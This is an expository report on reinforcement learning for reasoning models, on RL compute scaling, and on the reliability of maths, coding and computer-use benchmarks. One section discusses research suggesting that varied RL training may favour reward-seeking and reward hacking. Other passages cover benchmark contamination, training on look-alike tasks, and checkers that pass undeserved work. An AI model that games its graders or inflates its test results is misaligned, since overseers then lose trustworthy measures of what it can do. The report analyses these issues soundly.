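Chess lets researchers study individual decisions because a program can evaluate every move. In *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, Shen, Li and colleagues (2026) trained models with 5 million to 1 billion parameters on human games, taught them to write out possible continuations before choosing a move, and then applied RL on puzzles. On easy puzzles, RL mostly strengthened correct moves that the model already preferred. On hard puzzles, it sometimes raised the probability of correct moves that had been almost absent, but it also reinforced wrong ones. Pass@1 rose throughout, while pass@16 stayed nearly flat for the larger models. A single average score would not have shown that the training runs that strengthened existing preferences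 also made some of these rare correct moves more likely.

In October 2026, Cheng, Huang and colleagues published the most careful attempt to reconcile these findings, *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*. They trained a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model and a 12-billion-parameter Gemma model on 48,000 mathematics problems and compared each with its starting point at up to 1,024 attempts per problem. On most mathematics tests, pass@1 rose and pass@1024 fell, as Yue and colleagues would have predicted. But on BoxNet, a reasoning task that the Qwen base model rarely solved, pass@1 rose from 3.8% to 9.9% and pass@1024 from 34% to 51%. Coverage generally grew on tasks where the base model started out weak.

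They also sorted answers by approach, taking 16 from each Qwen model for each of 240 questions. The average number of different approaches per question fell from 3.24 in the base model to 2.66 in the trained model. Yet 12.7% of the trained model's answers used an approach found in none of the base model's 16 answers to the same question. One coding task was to find the places where one pattern occurs close to another. All 16 of the base model's answers compared the occurrences pair by pair, while 11 of the trained model's 16 used binary search, a much faster method that repeatedly halves the range being searched.

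Sixteen answers are too few to establish that the base model would never have tried binary search. An approach it uses in 5% of its answers would be missing from a sample of 16 about 44% of the time. Cheng and colleagues also show mathematically that coverage can grow or shrink even if RL only changes how often the model picks each approach it already has. RL can evidently take a model past what its base model finds in a thousand attempts, but nobody has yet shown that it can do so on hard tasks without rare successes to reinforce, easier parts to practise on, or a teacher.

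### Transfer from mathematics to code and other work

Developers would like training on mathematics to improve office work, because mathematics is much easier to check. In the experiments by Cheng and colleagues, training on mathematics alone always improved mathematics, but results elsewhere were mixed. The model in the binary search example had practised only on mathematics, so some transfer to code does occur. But after training on the same problems, the Qwen and Gemma models' results moved in opposite directions on many other tests. Adding 5,000 coding problems to Qwen's training improved its coding but did not help in every other area. It also reversed the change in coverage on CodeContests, a set of competition programming problems.

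Their explanation is that a model first chooses an approach and then carries it out. RL on mathematics makes some approaches more likely, both in mathematics and on any other task the model treats as similar. The score on a new task rises if the task suits those approaches and falls if it needs one that the mathematics training suppressed. For example, a habit of working towards one exact answer might help an agent total a column of expenses but hurt it when it should ask the employee which trip she means.

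Imitation had worse side effects. The Gemma model trained on 40,000 worked mathematics solutions from a larger Qwen model got worse on every test outside its training area. The Qwen model trained on the same solutions declined less, probably because the solutions were closer to its own style.

More varied training is a plausible remedy for narrow transfer because it favours strategies that work across environments. Suppose a developer can afford 10,000 rollouts. If they all take place on one expenses site, the model gets plenty of practice at both tricks that work only there and general habits, such as checking the page after each save. If the developer spreads the same 10,000 rollouts over 100 sites, the model gets only about 100 rollouts of practice at each site's tricks. It still gets up to 10,000 at the general habits, provided that what it learns on one site carries over to the next.

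*Toward a Science of RL Dynamics*, published on 3 December 2026 by Teun van der Weij and colleagues at Apollo Research, OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, makes such arguments quantitative. Their framework, trait selection decomposition, describes the training pressures that make a model's trait more or less common during RL, and they checked it against several kinds of RL training. It predicts that more varied training, with compute held fixed, favours traits that are rewarded across environments.

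Such traits can be bad. Working out what the grader will reward is useful in nearly every training environment, so variety may favour that habit too. *Physics of RL*, an earlier blog post, presents a toy model of the same idea in which the rarer such reasoning is at the start, the more environments it takes before the habit becomes dominant. The relation is roughly linear on log-log axes. This result depends on strong assumptions, for instance that reward-seeking gives an advantage on average and carries over to new environments at least as well as ordinary skills do, and the post's author warns against taking the details seriously. Still, a developer who adds environments to make an agent more general has some reason to watch for more reward hacking.

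### How gains grow with RL compute

Before a large pre-training run, a developer can train several small models and predict fairly well how the large one will turn out. RL had no equivalent until October 2025, when Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, used more than 400,000 hours of work by graphics processors (GPU-hours) to look for one. They found that the success rate R follows an S-shaped curve as RL compute C grows:

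R(C) = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid / C)^B)

R₀ is the success rate before RL, and A is the ceiling that the curve approaches with unlimited compute. C_mid is the compute at which the success rate is halfway from R₀ to A. B sets how steeply the curve climbs around that point.

For example, let R₀ be 20%, A be 60%, C_mid be 10,000 GPU-hours and B be 2, which is close to the value they found for their best recipe. The success rate reaches 40% after 10,000 GPU-hours, 52% after 20,000, 57.6% after 40,000 and 59.4% after 80,000. The last doubling uses four times as much additional compute as the first but raises the success rate by 1.8 points instead of 12.

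The recipe, ScaleRL, combines existing techniques. Its longest run took 100,000 GPU-hours on an eight-billion-parameter model, about six times as many as ProRL, an earlier experiment in which a small model found solutions beyond its base model's range. The researchers fitted the curve to the first 50,000 hours and extended it to 100,000, and the later results lay close to the prediction. A fit to the first 16,000 hours of a larger model's run was still accurate at 45,000. The researchers used three repeats of a shorter run to estimate the uncertainty in A at about two percentage points.

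This is good evidence that RL training can behave predictably, but the predictions reached only two or three times beyond the data, while developers make decisions about tenfold increases. A curve that has begun to flatten is also easy to extend. In the example above, a forecast of no change after 40,000 hours would have been wrong by less than two points. Shen and colleagues could not reliably estimate the ceiling from runs that stopped before the curve levelled off, so they used a straight line on a logarithmic compute scale instead. Cheng and colleagues tested both the flattening curve and the straight line, and found that their accuracy depended on the training mixture and the subject of the test.

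The success rate in these curves is also a narrow measure, because it comes from 1,000 held-out problems in the same collection as the training problems. Runs that used few problems per update kept improving on those held-out problems after they had stopped improving on other tests. Khatri and colleagues got equally clean curves when they trained on mathematics and code together, but left agents that act over many turns to future work, so the expense-claim agent may not follow the same curve.

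Changes to the training recipe can move the ceiling, which matters more for forecasts than the shape of the curve. Changing the rule that limits each update raised the ceiling substantially. The software that generates answers and the software that updates the model compute slightly different probabilities for the same token. A small fix for this mismatch, using more precise arithmetic in the final layer, raised the ceiling from 52% to 61% in an early version of the recipe. Letting the model write up to 32,000 tokens instead of 14,000 slowed the early gains but raised the final level. Other choices mainly affected how fast a run approached its ceiling. GRPO's much-debated division by the standard deviation made little difference.

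A larger model also had a much higher ceiling, and it passed the eight-billion-parameter model's best result with a sixth of the RL compute. A fitted ceiling therefore applies to one model trained with one recipe, not to RL in general. A developer who reaches it has a reason to change the model or the recipe.

### What pre-training contributes

The larger model's advantage suggests that returns to RL depend on the model it starts from. Shen and colleagues measured this directly in their chess experiments, using 36 combinations of pre-training and RL. Pre-training loss, which measures how badly a model predicts the next token, was a good predictor of puzzle performance after a given amount of RL. Models pre-trained on more games also improved faster during RL, and the gain from each tenfold increase in RL compute rose roughly in line with the logarithm of the number of pre-training tokens.

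The two kinds of training therefore complement each other. With a small total budget, spending nearly all of it on pre-training gave the best results, because RL could do little with a weakly pre-trained model. As the budget grew, the best share for RL rose from 5% to 32% for a model with 20 million parameters. For pass@16, extra pre-training often helped more than extra RL at any budget. This fits the view that pre-training mainly widens the range of problems a model can solve, while RL makes it solve them more reliably.

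Chess models with at most a billion parameters are far from commercial systems. The researchers also checked the pattern on a billion-parameter language model, using versions pre-trained on between 10 and 200 billion tokens of mathematical text. The versions with more pre-training again improved faster and reached higher final performance. This shows that the effect is not limited to chess, but it is little evidence of how large the effect would be in a model a thousand times larger.

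### How long RL compute can keep growing

In its first years, RL was inexpensive to scale up because developers were spending so little on it. OpenAI trained o3 with ten times as much compute as o1, a figure that almost certainly covers only the RL stage, and released it about four months after o1. In May 2025, Epoch AI pointed out that such jumps could not continue for long. Total compute in the largest training runs was growing about fourfold a year. Once RL makes up most of that total, it cannot keep growing faster than the total.

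The date follows from the growth rates. Tenfold every four months is a factor of 1.78 a month, and fourfold a year is a factor of 1.12. RL's share of the total therefore grows by a factor of about 1.58 each month. Starting from 1%, the share has room to grow a hundredfold, and

1.58^n = 100 gives n ≈ 10 months.

From a starting share of 10% it takes five months, and from 0.1% it takes fifteen, so a hundredfold difference in the starting share only triples the time. Estimates of the share vary widely. Epoch AI put the RL stage of DeepSeek-R1, an open Chinese model comparable to o1, at about 20% of the cost of pre-training. Khatri and colleagues give 3.75% for R1-Zero, a sister model. For Nvidia's Llama-Nemotron Ultra, which first learned from reasoning that other models had written, it was under 1%.

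The arithmetic shows when growth in RL compute has to slow, but not that models will stop improving. Epoch AI said only that their progress might slow as well. It added that other obstacles could arise earlier, such as a shortage of suitably hard and varied training problems. But it also allowed that better data and algorithms might have produced most of the progress so far.

How much a slowdown would matter depends on how much each tenfold increase in compute improves performance. The philosopher Toby Ord estimated this for RL in November 2025, in *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?*, using charts that OpenAI had published. Two charts released with o1 show its AIME score against RL compute and against inference compute, which is the compute a model uses when it answers. Over a hundredfold increase in compute, more inference raised the score from about 20% to 80%, while more RL raised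 it from about 33% to 66%. RL therefore gave about half as many points per tenfold increase, so matching the gain from a hundredfold increase in inference compute (two tenfold steps) would take about a 10,000-fold increase in RL compute (four steps).

In general, if a given gain takes some multiple of inference compute, getting it from RL takes the square of that multiple in RL compute. Ord checked this rule against later models. A chart from o3's launch fits it, with scores on another version of the exam rising from about 26% to 88% over a 10,000-fold increase in RL compute. The rule also implies that ten times as much RL compute should help about as much as three times as much inference compute, and o3 matched o1's results with about a third of the tokens. GPT-5 matched o3 with about a third of o3's tokens, although OpenAI has not said how much more RL compute it used for GPT-5.

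The cost of another tenfold increase in RL depends on how large RL already is. If RL costs 1% as much as pre-training, the increase raises the total from 1.01 to 1.10 times the cost of pre-training, or by 9%. If RL costs as much as pre-training, the total rises from 2 to 11 times that cost, which is 5.5 times as much. A chart from xAI suggested that Grok 4's RL cost had matched its pre-training cost in July 2025. Ord thought OpenAI, Google and Anthropic were probably close, and that one or two more jumps from RL were affordable. After that, he argued, most further gains would have to come from longer reasoning, which customers pay for on every request.

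In an earlier essay, the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (2025), Ord gave a reason for this inefficiency. In pre-training, a model gets about three bits of new information from every token. In RL with a pass-or-fail reward, it gets at most one bit per rollout, and it reaches that maximum only when it succeeds about half the time. This works out to at most 0.0001 bits per token for a 10,000-token rollout, and around a millionth of a bit per token for a long agent task that takes a million tokens. He concluded that RL would make models very good at what they practise without the broad, unplanned improvements that came with pre-training.

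Ord acknowledges three weaknesses in this argument. The figures are upper limits on what a model could learn, partial credit can provide more than one bit, and a bit about whether the task succeeded may be far more useful than a bit about the wording of an internet comment. Cheng and colleagues measured mixed transfer, roughly as Ord predicted, but only in short runs on small models.

The exchange rate of 10,000 to 100 is similarly uncertain. It is based on slopes read from charts for one company's models, mostly on one mathematics exam, and percentage points on an exam are not a natural unit of ability. The first o1 chart, read literally, gives a factor closer to 4,000 than 10,000. The direction is probably right, since several comparisons support it, but the exact ratio could easily be different for computer use.

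### Growth since the warnings, and the replies

In January 2026, Kourabi and Patel wrote in *RL Environments and RL for Science* (2026) that increases in RL compute were producing major gains and that the leading companies were still concentrating on it. The companies do not publish how much of their compute goes to RL, so outsiders cannot tell whether or when each one stopped making tenfold increases. If OpenAI kept up that pace after o3, then by some point in 2026 its RL scaling would have reached the limit that Epoch AI described.

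Progress in capabilities has not visibly slowed. GPT-6 Astra's large gains over its predecessor came in September 2026, well after both warnings, and GPT-6.2 Astra then beat it on a test of professional work at a much lower cost. These results fit poorly with the expectation that further gains would come mainly from customers paying for longer reasoning. They do not refute Ord's estimate of how much RL compute alone improves models, because these models also differ from their predecessors in ways other than RL compute.

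The replies to him are mainly about those other ways. Better algorithms get more from the same compute. *On Predictability of Reinforcement Learning Dynamics for Large Language Models* (2025) reports that RL changes a model's parameters mostly along one direction and at a steady rate. Training briefly and extrapolating the remaining changes can therefore be up to 2.5 times faster while keeping more than 96% of the reasoning performance. Scores on the o3 chart rise about 15 points for each tenfold increase in compute, so a 2.5-fold increase would add about six points. The changes that raised the ceiling in the ScaleRL experiments are potentially more valuable, since no amount of extra compute could have replaced them.

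Better base models are a second source of gains, and this source has the strongest evidence, because the chess experiments, the check on mathematics and the larger ScaleRL model all support it. When a developer improves its pre-training, RL starts from a higher level of performance and improves it faster. But better pre-training also uses compute, which comes from the same budget as RL.

Cheaper inference lowers the cost of both training and using a reasoning model, because RL consists largely of generating rollouts and customers pay for the finished model's reasoning. Some of the time and expense of a rollout comes from outside the model. Chen, Faria and colleagues, in *DR Tulu 2*, trained a small research agent on a simulated web search instead of a real one. Search waiting time fell from 186 seconds per rollout to 0.8, and search fees fell from $4,548 to $17.52. On the live web, the agent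 scored 38.2%, compared with 35.4% after training on live searches and 27.5% before training. These savings apply to agents that spend much of their time waiting for other computers. A model that only solves equations would benefit little.

All three replies rely on savings that can mostly happen only once. On the o3 slope, increasing RL compute tenfold every four months adds about 46 points a year to a test score in the middle of its range, while increasing it fourfold a year adds about 9. To make up the difference, developers would have to find improvements worth a 250-fold increase in RL compute every year, equivalent to about six 2.5-fold speed-ups. Gains from new base models and higher ceilings could be much larger than 2.5-fold, but nobody has measured how often they occur.

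## Tests of mathematics, science and coding

Reasoning models show their clearest gains on tests with checkable answers. These tests are cheap to run on every new model, and nobody has to judge the quality of the work. They also resemble the problems used in RL training, so they probably show reasoning models at their best.

### Two years of rising scores

Before reasoning models, the standard test of knowledge was MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering dozens of subjects. Kaliaperumal (2026), in *From BERT to Frontier Agents*, reports that the best score rose from 43.9% for GPT-3 in 2020 to 86.4% for GPT-4 in 2023 and 91.8% for o1 in late 2024. Human experts would score an estimated 89.8%. By 2024 the leading models' scores were too close together to rank the models.

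The Center for AI Safety and the data company Scale AI made a much harder exam, Humanity's Last Exam, with questions from many disciplines. When Phan and colleagues introduced it in *Humanity's Last Exam* (2025), the best model scored 8% on the full set. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) reports that Claude Fable 5.2 scored 74.2% with tools in November 2026. Tools usually means web search and a way to run code, so part of the rise may come from looking things up.

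The exam's makers have since issued HLE-Diamond, a refined set of 1,000 questions on which models can still improve. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 68% in independent testing by the firm Artificial Analysis in October 2026. A month later, the firm's *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) ranked Fable 5.2 first on HLE-Diamond and GPT-6.2 Astra second.

Claude Opus 5 earned all 42 points without tools on the problems of the 2026 International Mathematical Olympiad, the leading contest for school students. However, Anthropic ran the test after the contest and used its own grading protocol.

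The best-known coding test is SWE-bench Verified. Each task gives the model the code of a real open-source project and a problem someone reported on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. The model edits the code, and automated tests then check whether the problem is fixed.

Kaliaperumal measures progress on it by the odds of solving a task, which are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure:

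odds = p / (1 − p)

At 50% the odds are 1, at 80% they are 4, and at 95% they are 19. Percentages hide progress near the top of a test, because a model that goes from 90% to 95% gains only five points but makes half as many mistakes. The odds more than double, from 9 to 19. These are some of the scores he collected:

| Release | Model | Score (%) | Odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 49.0 | 0.96 |
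| May 2025 | Claude Opus 4 | 72.5 | 2.6 |
| November 2025 | Claude Opus 4.5 | 76.8 | 3.3 |
| April 2026 | GPT-5.5 | 85.1 | 5.7 |
| July 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol | 96.2 | 25 |
| July 2026 | Claude Opus 5 | 97.0 | 32 |

A straight line fitted to the logarithm of the odds for 14 models shows the odds multiplying by about 5.8 each year. At that rate, a score of 49% would rise to 85% after one year and 97% after two. The score would gain 36 points in the first year but only 12 in the second, even though the odds grew at a constant rate.

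The odds grew about 3.3-fold a year between October 2024 and April 2026, then nearly sixfold in the next three months. Some of that jump may be due to the change of tester, because GPT-5.5's score came from its developer and the July scores came from an independent tester with its own harness. Small changes in score also have a large effect on the odds at this level. Going from 96% to 97% raises them by about a third.

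OpenAI recommends SWE-bench Pro, a harder successor to SWE-bench Verified. The leading models' scores on it still differed clearly in July 2026, with Claude Fable 5 at 80.0% and GPT-5.6 Sol at 64.6%. On SWE-bench Verified, GPT-5.6 Sol led Claude Fable 5 by 1.2 points.

### Leaked answers and broken tests

Contamination happens when a test's questions or answers get into a model's training data. SWE-bench Verified is especially exposed because the projects and their programmers' eventual fixes are public. If a model could solve 70% of the tasks without memorisation but had memorised the fixes for a random fifth of them, it would score 76% (20% plus 70% of the remaining 80%).

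OpenAI released SWE-bench Verified in August 2024 and stopped using it 18 months later. OpenAI's *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified* (2026) cites leakage into training data and faulty tests as the reasons. It discusses contamination in models from three companies: GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash. A test can be faulty because it requires one particular way of writing the fix, or because it checks for something the task description never mentioned.

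The successor, SWE-bench Pro, has similar problems. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* (July 2026) estimated that about 30% of its tasks are broken. Fable 5 scored 80%. Even if it passed every sound task, it must also have passed about a third of the broken ones, unless the estimate is well off. Some of these may accept wrong solutions, and others may have unstated requirements that the model guessed or had seen before. The score alone cannot distinguish these explanations, only some of which reflect programming skill.

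Contamination and faulty tests can push scores in opposite directions, and nobody outside the companies can easily work out the net effect. In *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards*, Ganhotra (2026) proposes that every leaderboard include an audit trail with audit results, any hidden requirements, leakage checks, and a second score on a cleaner subset of the tasks. Epoch AI began auditing benchmarks in autumn 2026. In one batch of reviews, it verified one benchmark, found three flawed, and lacked the information to judge four others (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*).

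A developer can also inflate a score without a leak, by training on tasks similar to those in the test. Claude Opus 5 set a record of 30.2% on ARC-AGI-3, which tests learning in unfamiliar environments. But on Witness, a separate set of puzzles kept out of training, it was statistically tied with Fable 5 and the Chinese model Kimi K3. Kaliaperumal takes this as a sign that Opus 5 had trained on puzzles similar to those in ARC-AGI-3. The model did gain a skill, but a narrower one than its record score suggests, which is similar to the mixed transfer in the training experiments.

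### Results that no answer key contained

Four results from 2026 avoid these problems, because nobody had the answers when the models were trained.

In May, an internal OpenAI model disproved Paul Erdős's 1946 conjecture about how many pairs of points in a plane can lie exactly one unit apart. Erdős thought that as points are added, the largest possible number of such pairs grows only slightly faster than the number of points. The disproof shows that it grows faster than that. Nine outside mathematicians verified the disproof, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI shifts the boundary of automated reasoning* (2026).

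By July, a counterexample found with Anthropic's model Fable had shown that the Jacobian conjecture is false in three or more dimensions. The conjecture concerns maps that turn one list of numbers into another using only addition and multiplication. For example, the map that takes (x, y) to (x, y + x²) can be undone by subtracting x². A quantity called the Jacobian determinant measures how much a map stretches space around each point, and for this map it is 1 everywhere. The conjecture was that if a map's determinant is the same non-zero number everywhere, another map of the same kind undoes it. A single map with such a determinant that sends two different points to the same place is enough to refute this. The mathematician Terence Tao wrote in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026) that the example is extremely quick to verify but very unlikely to turn up in a brute-force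 search.

The third result concerns the Fourier transform, which breaks a signal into its component frequencies. The standard method, from the 1960s, takes about n log n steps for n measurements. On 6 October, OpenAI published AI-generated algorithms that need very slightly fewer steps for the transform and for multiplying large integers, as the computer scientist Scott Aaronson described in *The Mathocalypse* (2026). The mathematician David Harvey noted that experts widely believed n log n was the best possible for multiplication.

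On 24 November, OpenAI settled how many operations the Fourier transform needs in the standard linear-circuit model, a simplified computer that can only add numbers and multiply them by constants. Transforming n measurements takes about n√(log n) operations, and no method in this model can do better. Andreas Maier's *The FFT Is Not Optimal, OpenAI Claims* (2026) reports that the result has a proof in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. The usual method, the fast Fourier transform, takes about n log n operations. For a million measurements, log n is about 20 and its square root about 4.5, but these formulas leave out constant factors, so the new method is not necessarily faster on a real computer.

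Also in November, an AI-assisted proof settled the Riemann hypothesis, which dates from 1859 and is closely tied to the distribution of prime numbers. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis et al., 2026) cites a Lean formalisation of the generalised hypothesis, which covers a larger family of functions.

These results are strong evidence against the claim that models only repeat memorised test answers. No training data contained the proofs, and for integer multiplication, a model relying on the literature would have gone in the wrong direction. The models surely drew on methods from their training data, just as mathematicians draw on methods they have read about.

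### The advantage of being able to check

A model that nearly always fails to prove a theorem can still prove it if it gets enough attempts, because only one has to succeed and a computer can discard the failures. Nobody has published how many attempts these four results took, or how many other open problems the same models failed to solve, so the results show what the models can do at their best but not how often they succeed.

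Kaliaperumal tested a small Qwen model on 100 school mathematics problems. It solved 58 of them with a single answer. When it wrote four answers to each problem and he took the most common one, it solved 62, a difference that could easily be chance. At least one of the four answers was right on 79 problems, so using a perfect checker to choose among the four would have solved 21 more problems than a single answer did.

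Much office work has no such checker. An analyst's report may contain only true statements and still miss the point, and noticing this may take a reader as long as writing a better report. This limits what repeated attempts and RL can achieve in office work, so progress on open problems in mathematics is weak evidence of progress there.

Unsupervised work also needs reliability, which tests of peak ability don't measure. Kelly and colleagues at Google asked 18 models 544 simple questions, such as how many coffee mugs in the foreground of a picture have no steam rising from them. They grouped the questions into families of four close variants. The top five models answered 96 to 98% correctly on a single attempt. When they had to succeed consistently across repeated attempts and variants, their average fell to 85.8%. Independent errors would produce roughly this drop, since a model that is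 right 97% of the time gets four in a row right about 89% of the time. Of the errors, 73% were in reading images, where extra reasoning helped much less than with text. A computer-use agent works from screenshots, so this weakness affects it more than it affects a model that proves theorems.

### How the Epoch Capabilities Index joins benchmarks

Besides saturating at the top, benchmarks fail to distinguish between models that are too weak for them. Ho, Denain and colleagues, who developed the method behind the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), point out that a bad model and a terrible one both score 0%. Models pass quickly through the range in which a benchmark can tell them apart, so no single benchmark can show a long trend.

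In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), they join many benchmarks on one scale. Every model has an ability C. Every benchmark has a difficulty D and a slope a, which is high if its questions are all about equally hard. A logistic curve, which is S-shaped, gives the expected score:

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

When ability equals difficulty, the expected score is 50%. For example, take two invented benchmarks that both have a slope of 0.2, with difficulties of 140 and 155:

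| Ability of model | Easier test, D = 140 | Harder test, D = 155 |
|---|---|---|
| 130 | 12% | 1% |
| 140 | 50% | 5% |
| 150 | 88% | 27% |
| 160 | 98% | 73% |
| 170 | 99.8% | 95% |

Between abilities of 130 and 140, scores on the easier test rise by 38 points, while scores on the harder one barely change. Between 160 and 170, the easier test is nearly saturated and its scores rise by less than two points, while scores on the harder test rise by 22.

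In practice, the abilities and difficulties are unknown and have to be worked out from the scores. This is possible because some models take both tests. Rearranging the formula gives

C − D = ln(score / (1 − score)) / a

where the fraction is again the odds. A model that scores 88% on the easier test must be about 10 points above that test's difficulty. If it scores 27% on the harder test, it is about 5 points below that one's. The harder test is therefore 15 points more difficult than the easier one. Now suppose an old model took only the easier test and scored 50%, and a new model took only the harder test and scored 73%. The new one is at 155 + 5 = 160 and the old one at 140, so they are 20 points apart, even though they have no test in common.

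Ho and colleagues estimated the models' abilities and the benchmarks' difficulties and slopes together, using 1,324 scores of 179 models on 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of all possible pairings. They adjusted these estimates until the predicted scores were as close as possible to the real ones. Only differences between the numbers matter, so Epoch AI fixes two points on the scale, setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. It rates only models with results on at least four benchmarks.

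Scores near 100% contain little information about ability. On the easier test above, going from 50% to 51% corresponds to 0.2 points of ability, but going from 98% to 99% corresponds to 3.5 points, and a couple of faulty questions could cause that one-percentage-point difference. A score of exactly 100% would imply infinite ability. In November 2026, Epoch AI moved to a Bayesian method, which Barry (2026) introduced in *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model*. It gives better-justified ranges of uncertainty and the probability that one model is better than another. Within days, Tim H criticized the method in *Epoch's newly Bayesian ECI is sensitive to how 100% scores are clipped* (2026). Clipping means replacing a perfect score with one slightly below it.

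Epoch AI's overall index describes a model with one number, which can hide differences between subjects, but Epoch also calculates separate indices for mathematics and software. Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that GPT-6 Astra scored 166 overall, 170 in mathematics and 164 in software, while Claude Fable 5.1 scored 164 overall and 167 in software. The overall ranking would have misled a company choosing a model to write its code. Using one number matters less for a long trend across many models, unless the benchmarks as a group leave out important kinds of work.

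### The latest trend

Using data from 1 September 2026, Epoch AI fitted one straight line to the 13 reasoning models that set a record on release, and another to the 10 earlier models without reasoning that did the same. The line for reasoning models rises by 14 index points a year, and the line for the earlier models rises by 6. By this measure, progress became more than twice as fast around the time reasoning models appeared.

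Results over a few months can be misleading in either direction. Fable 5 set a record of 162.5 on 9 June 2026, and no model had beaten it by mid-August, when the trend line was two points higher. That summer could have looked like a plateau, but GPT-6 Astra set a new record in September, and Claude Fable 5.2, released on 9 November, scored 174. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, note that this score was above the earlier trend but "just one data point".

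The September fit put the trend at about 168 for mid-November, with a 90% chance that the next record would fall between 164 and 174. Fable 5.2 was at the upper edge of that range. But its score is not strictly comparable with the September forecast, because Epoch AI re-estimates every score as new results come in. By November it had revised GPT-6 Astra's score from 166 to 169. If a similar shift has raised Fable 5.2's score, the model is only about three points above the trend. So there is no sign of a plateau in the index, and not yet much evidence of a further acceleration.

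The index also inherits the weaknesses of its benchmarks. Developers can train for them, and Epoch AI sees some evidence that the makers of open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, do so more aggressively. In its earlier report on the change of pace, Epoch AI cautioned that tasks whose correctness is harder to verify may not have sped up as much, and said it wanted more benchmarks from outside programming and mathematics. Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra top the index, but neither met the standard that Epoch AI expects of its own employees, as Hong (2026) found in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*

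## Tests of browser and desktop agents

Testing a computer-use agent, like training one, requires a computer that can be reset and a program that checks the agent's work. Either the computer or the checking program can be faulty, so the scores need more interpretation than scores on mathematics or code tests.

### OSWorld and its repaired version

*OSWorld* contains 369 tasks on a desktop computer that runs Ubuntu Linux, with ordinary programs such as Chrome and the office suite LibreOffice. One task is to change the first two paragraphs of a document to double line spacing. When the agent stops, a small program written for that task inspects the saved document. It checks only the final state, so the agent can use menus, keyboard shortcuts or any other method. The median task takes a person about two minutes.

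In the original 2024 study, people completed about 72% of the tasks and the best AI agent completed about 12%. No agent completed more than 7% of the tasks that involved several applications.

Over the next 15 months, AI companies and other users reported about 300 faults, even though XLANG Lab had spent over 400 hours checking the tasks before their first release. The lab's *Introducing OSWorld-Verified* (2025) describes the repair, which took about ten people two months. The team mostly changed the checking programs rather than the tasks, so that old and new scores would stay roughly comparable. In the line-spacing task, for example, an empty line separates the two paragraphs. A careful person might or might not change the spacing of that line too, and the repaired checker accepts both.

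XLANG Lab also began running other groups' agents itself, on one platform, and publishing the results on a verified leaderboard. Yutori's *OSWorld-Verified Leaderboard* (2026) reproduces that leaderboard. It lists single models that work only from screenshots separately from larger systems, which add parts such as a second model that locates buttons, a tool for writing code, or a procedure for choosing among several attempts.

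| Up to | Best single model | Score (%) | Best multi-part system | Score (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early August 2025 | Claude Sonnet 4 | 43.9 | CoAct-1 | 60.8 |
| End of October 2025 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 62.9 | Agent S3 with GPT-5 | 69.9 |
| End of May 2026 | Holo3 | 80.4 | Pointer with Claude Opus 4.7 | 83.6 |
| Early August 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 86.0 | Intelligence-Indeed Agent | 90.2 |

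The extra software added 17 points in the summer of 2025 and about four points a year later. This is only a rough measure because the rows compare different underlying models, but it suggests that newer models can do much of what the extra software used to do. Some of the advantage also came from additional computation. Agent S3 scored 62.6% when it tried each task once and 69.9% when it tried each one ten times and picked the best attempt.

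Fable 5's score is 14 points above the human one. However, the human figure dates from before the repair, when faulty checkers would have rejected some correct work by people too. The comparison is therefore good evidence that agents can complete short desktop tasks about as often as people, but weaker evidence that they are better at them.

Scores also depend on the maximum number of steps allowed, and a higher limit helps some models much more than others. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 42.9% with 15 steps, 58.1% with 50 and 62.9% with 100. The model behind OpenAI's Operator scored 26.0%, 31.3% and 30.5% at the same limits. Extra steps are useful only to an agent that can detect a mistake and try something else. Most leaderboard entries come from a single run, so differences of two or three points may be due to chance. Claude Sonnet 4 scored 2.5 points lower with 100 steps than with 50, and it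 is hard to see why extra steps would have hurt it.

### Wrong verdicts and changing websites

The repair did not remove every fault. In *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents*, Dong, Ma and colleagues (2026) checked whether agents had really failed in 150 attempts that five tests had recorded as failures. Two language models reviewed every attempt, including the screenshots. Two groups of people, who did not see the models' verdicts, then reviewed 104 of the attempts, including all those on which the models disagreed.

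The researchers found that 15.3% of the recorded failures (95% confidence interval 10 to 22%) were due to faults in the test rather than the agent. In about two-thirds of these cases, the agent had done the task but the checker rejected its solution. In the rest, the task was impossible. For example, one OSWorld task asks for the battery percentage, but the simulated computer has no battery. All 57 OSWorld failures came from the repaired version of the benchmark, and ten of them (17.5%) were due to such faults.

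Grading errors make up a larger share of an agent's recorded failures as the agent improves. If a checker always rejects correct solutions to 7% of the tasks, those tasks account for about a sixth of the failures of an agent that scores 60%, and half the failures of one that scores 86%. Epoch AI estimates that about 10% of OSWorld's tasks have errors serious enough to make them invalid. An agent that failed all of those and completed everything else would score 90%, almost exactly the best system's current score. The test is therefore close to saturation, and a gain of a few more points would be weak evidence of greater skill.

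The errors can also inflate an agent's score. Dong and colleagues examined only recorded failures, so they could not count tasks wrongly marked as passed. Experts who reviewed the checking programs that Lv and colleagues used for training found that about one pass in ten was undeserved. Some of OSWorld's checkers may have the same weakness.

Tasks on live websites also break as the sites change. XLANG Lab reports that an internet speed-testing site removed the button for exporting results, which one task depended on, and that a car-hire company began showing visitors a CAPTCHA. The team sometimes had to replace heavily protected sites with similar ones, such as SeatGeek with Ticketek. Eight tasks use Google Drive and, according to *OSWorld*, can fail during set-up, before the agent has done anything. A rise in scores from one year to the next may partly reflect which websites were blocking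 bots at the time.

### Screen tasks solved from the command line

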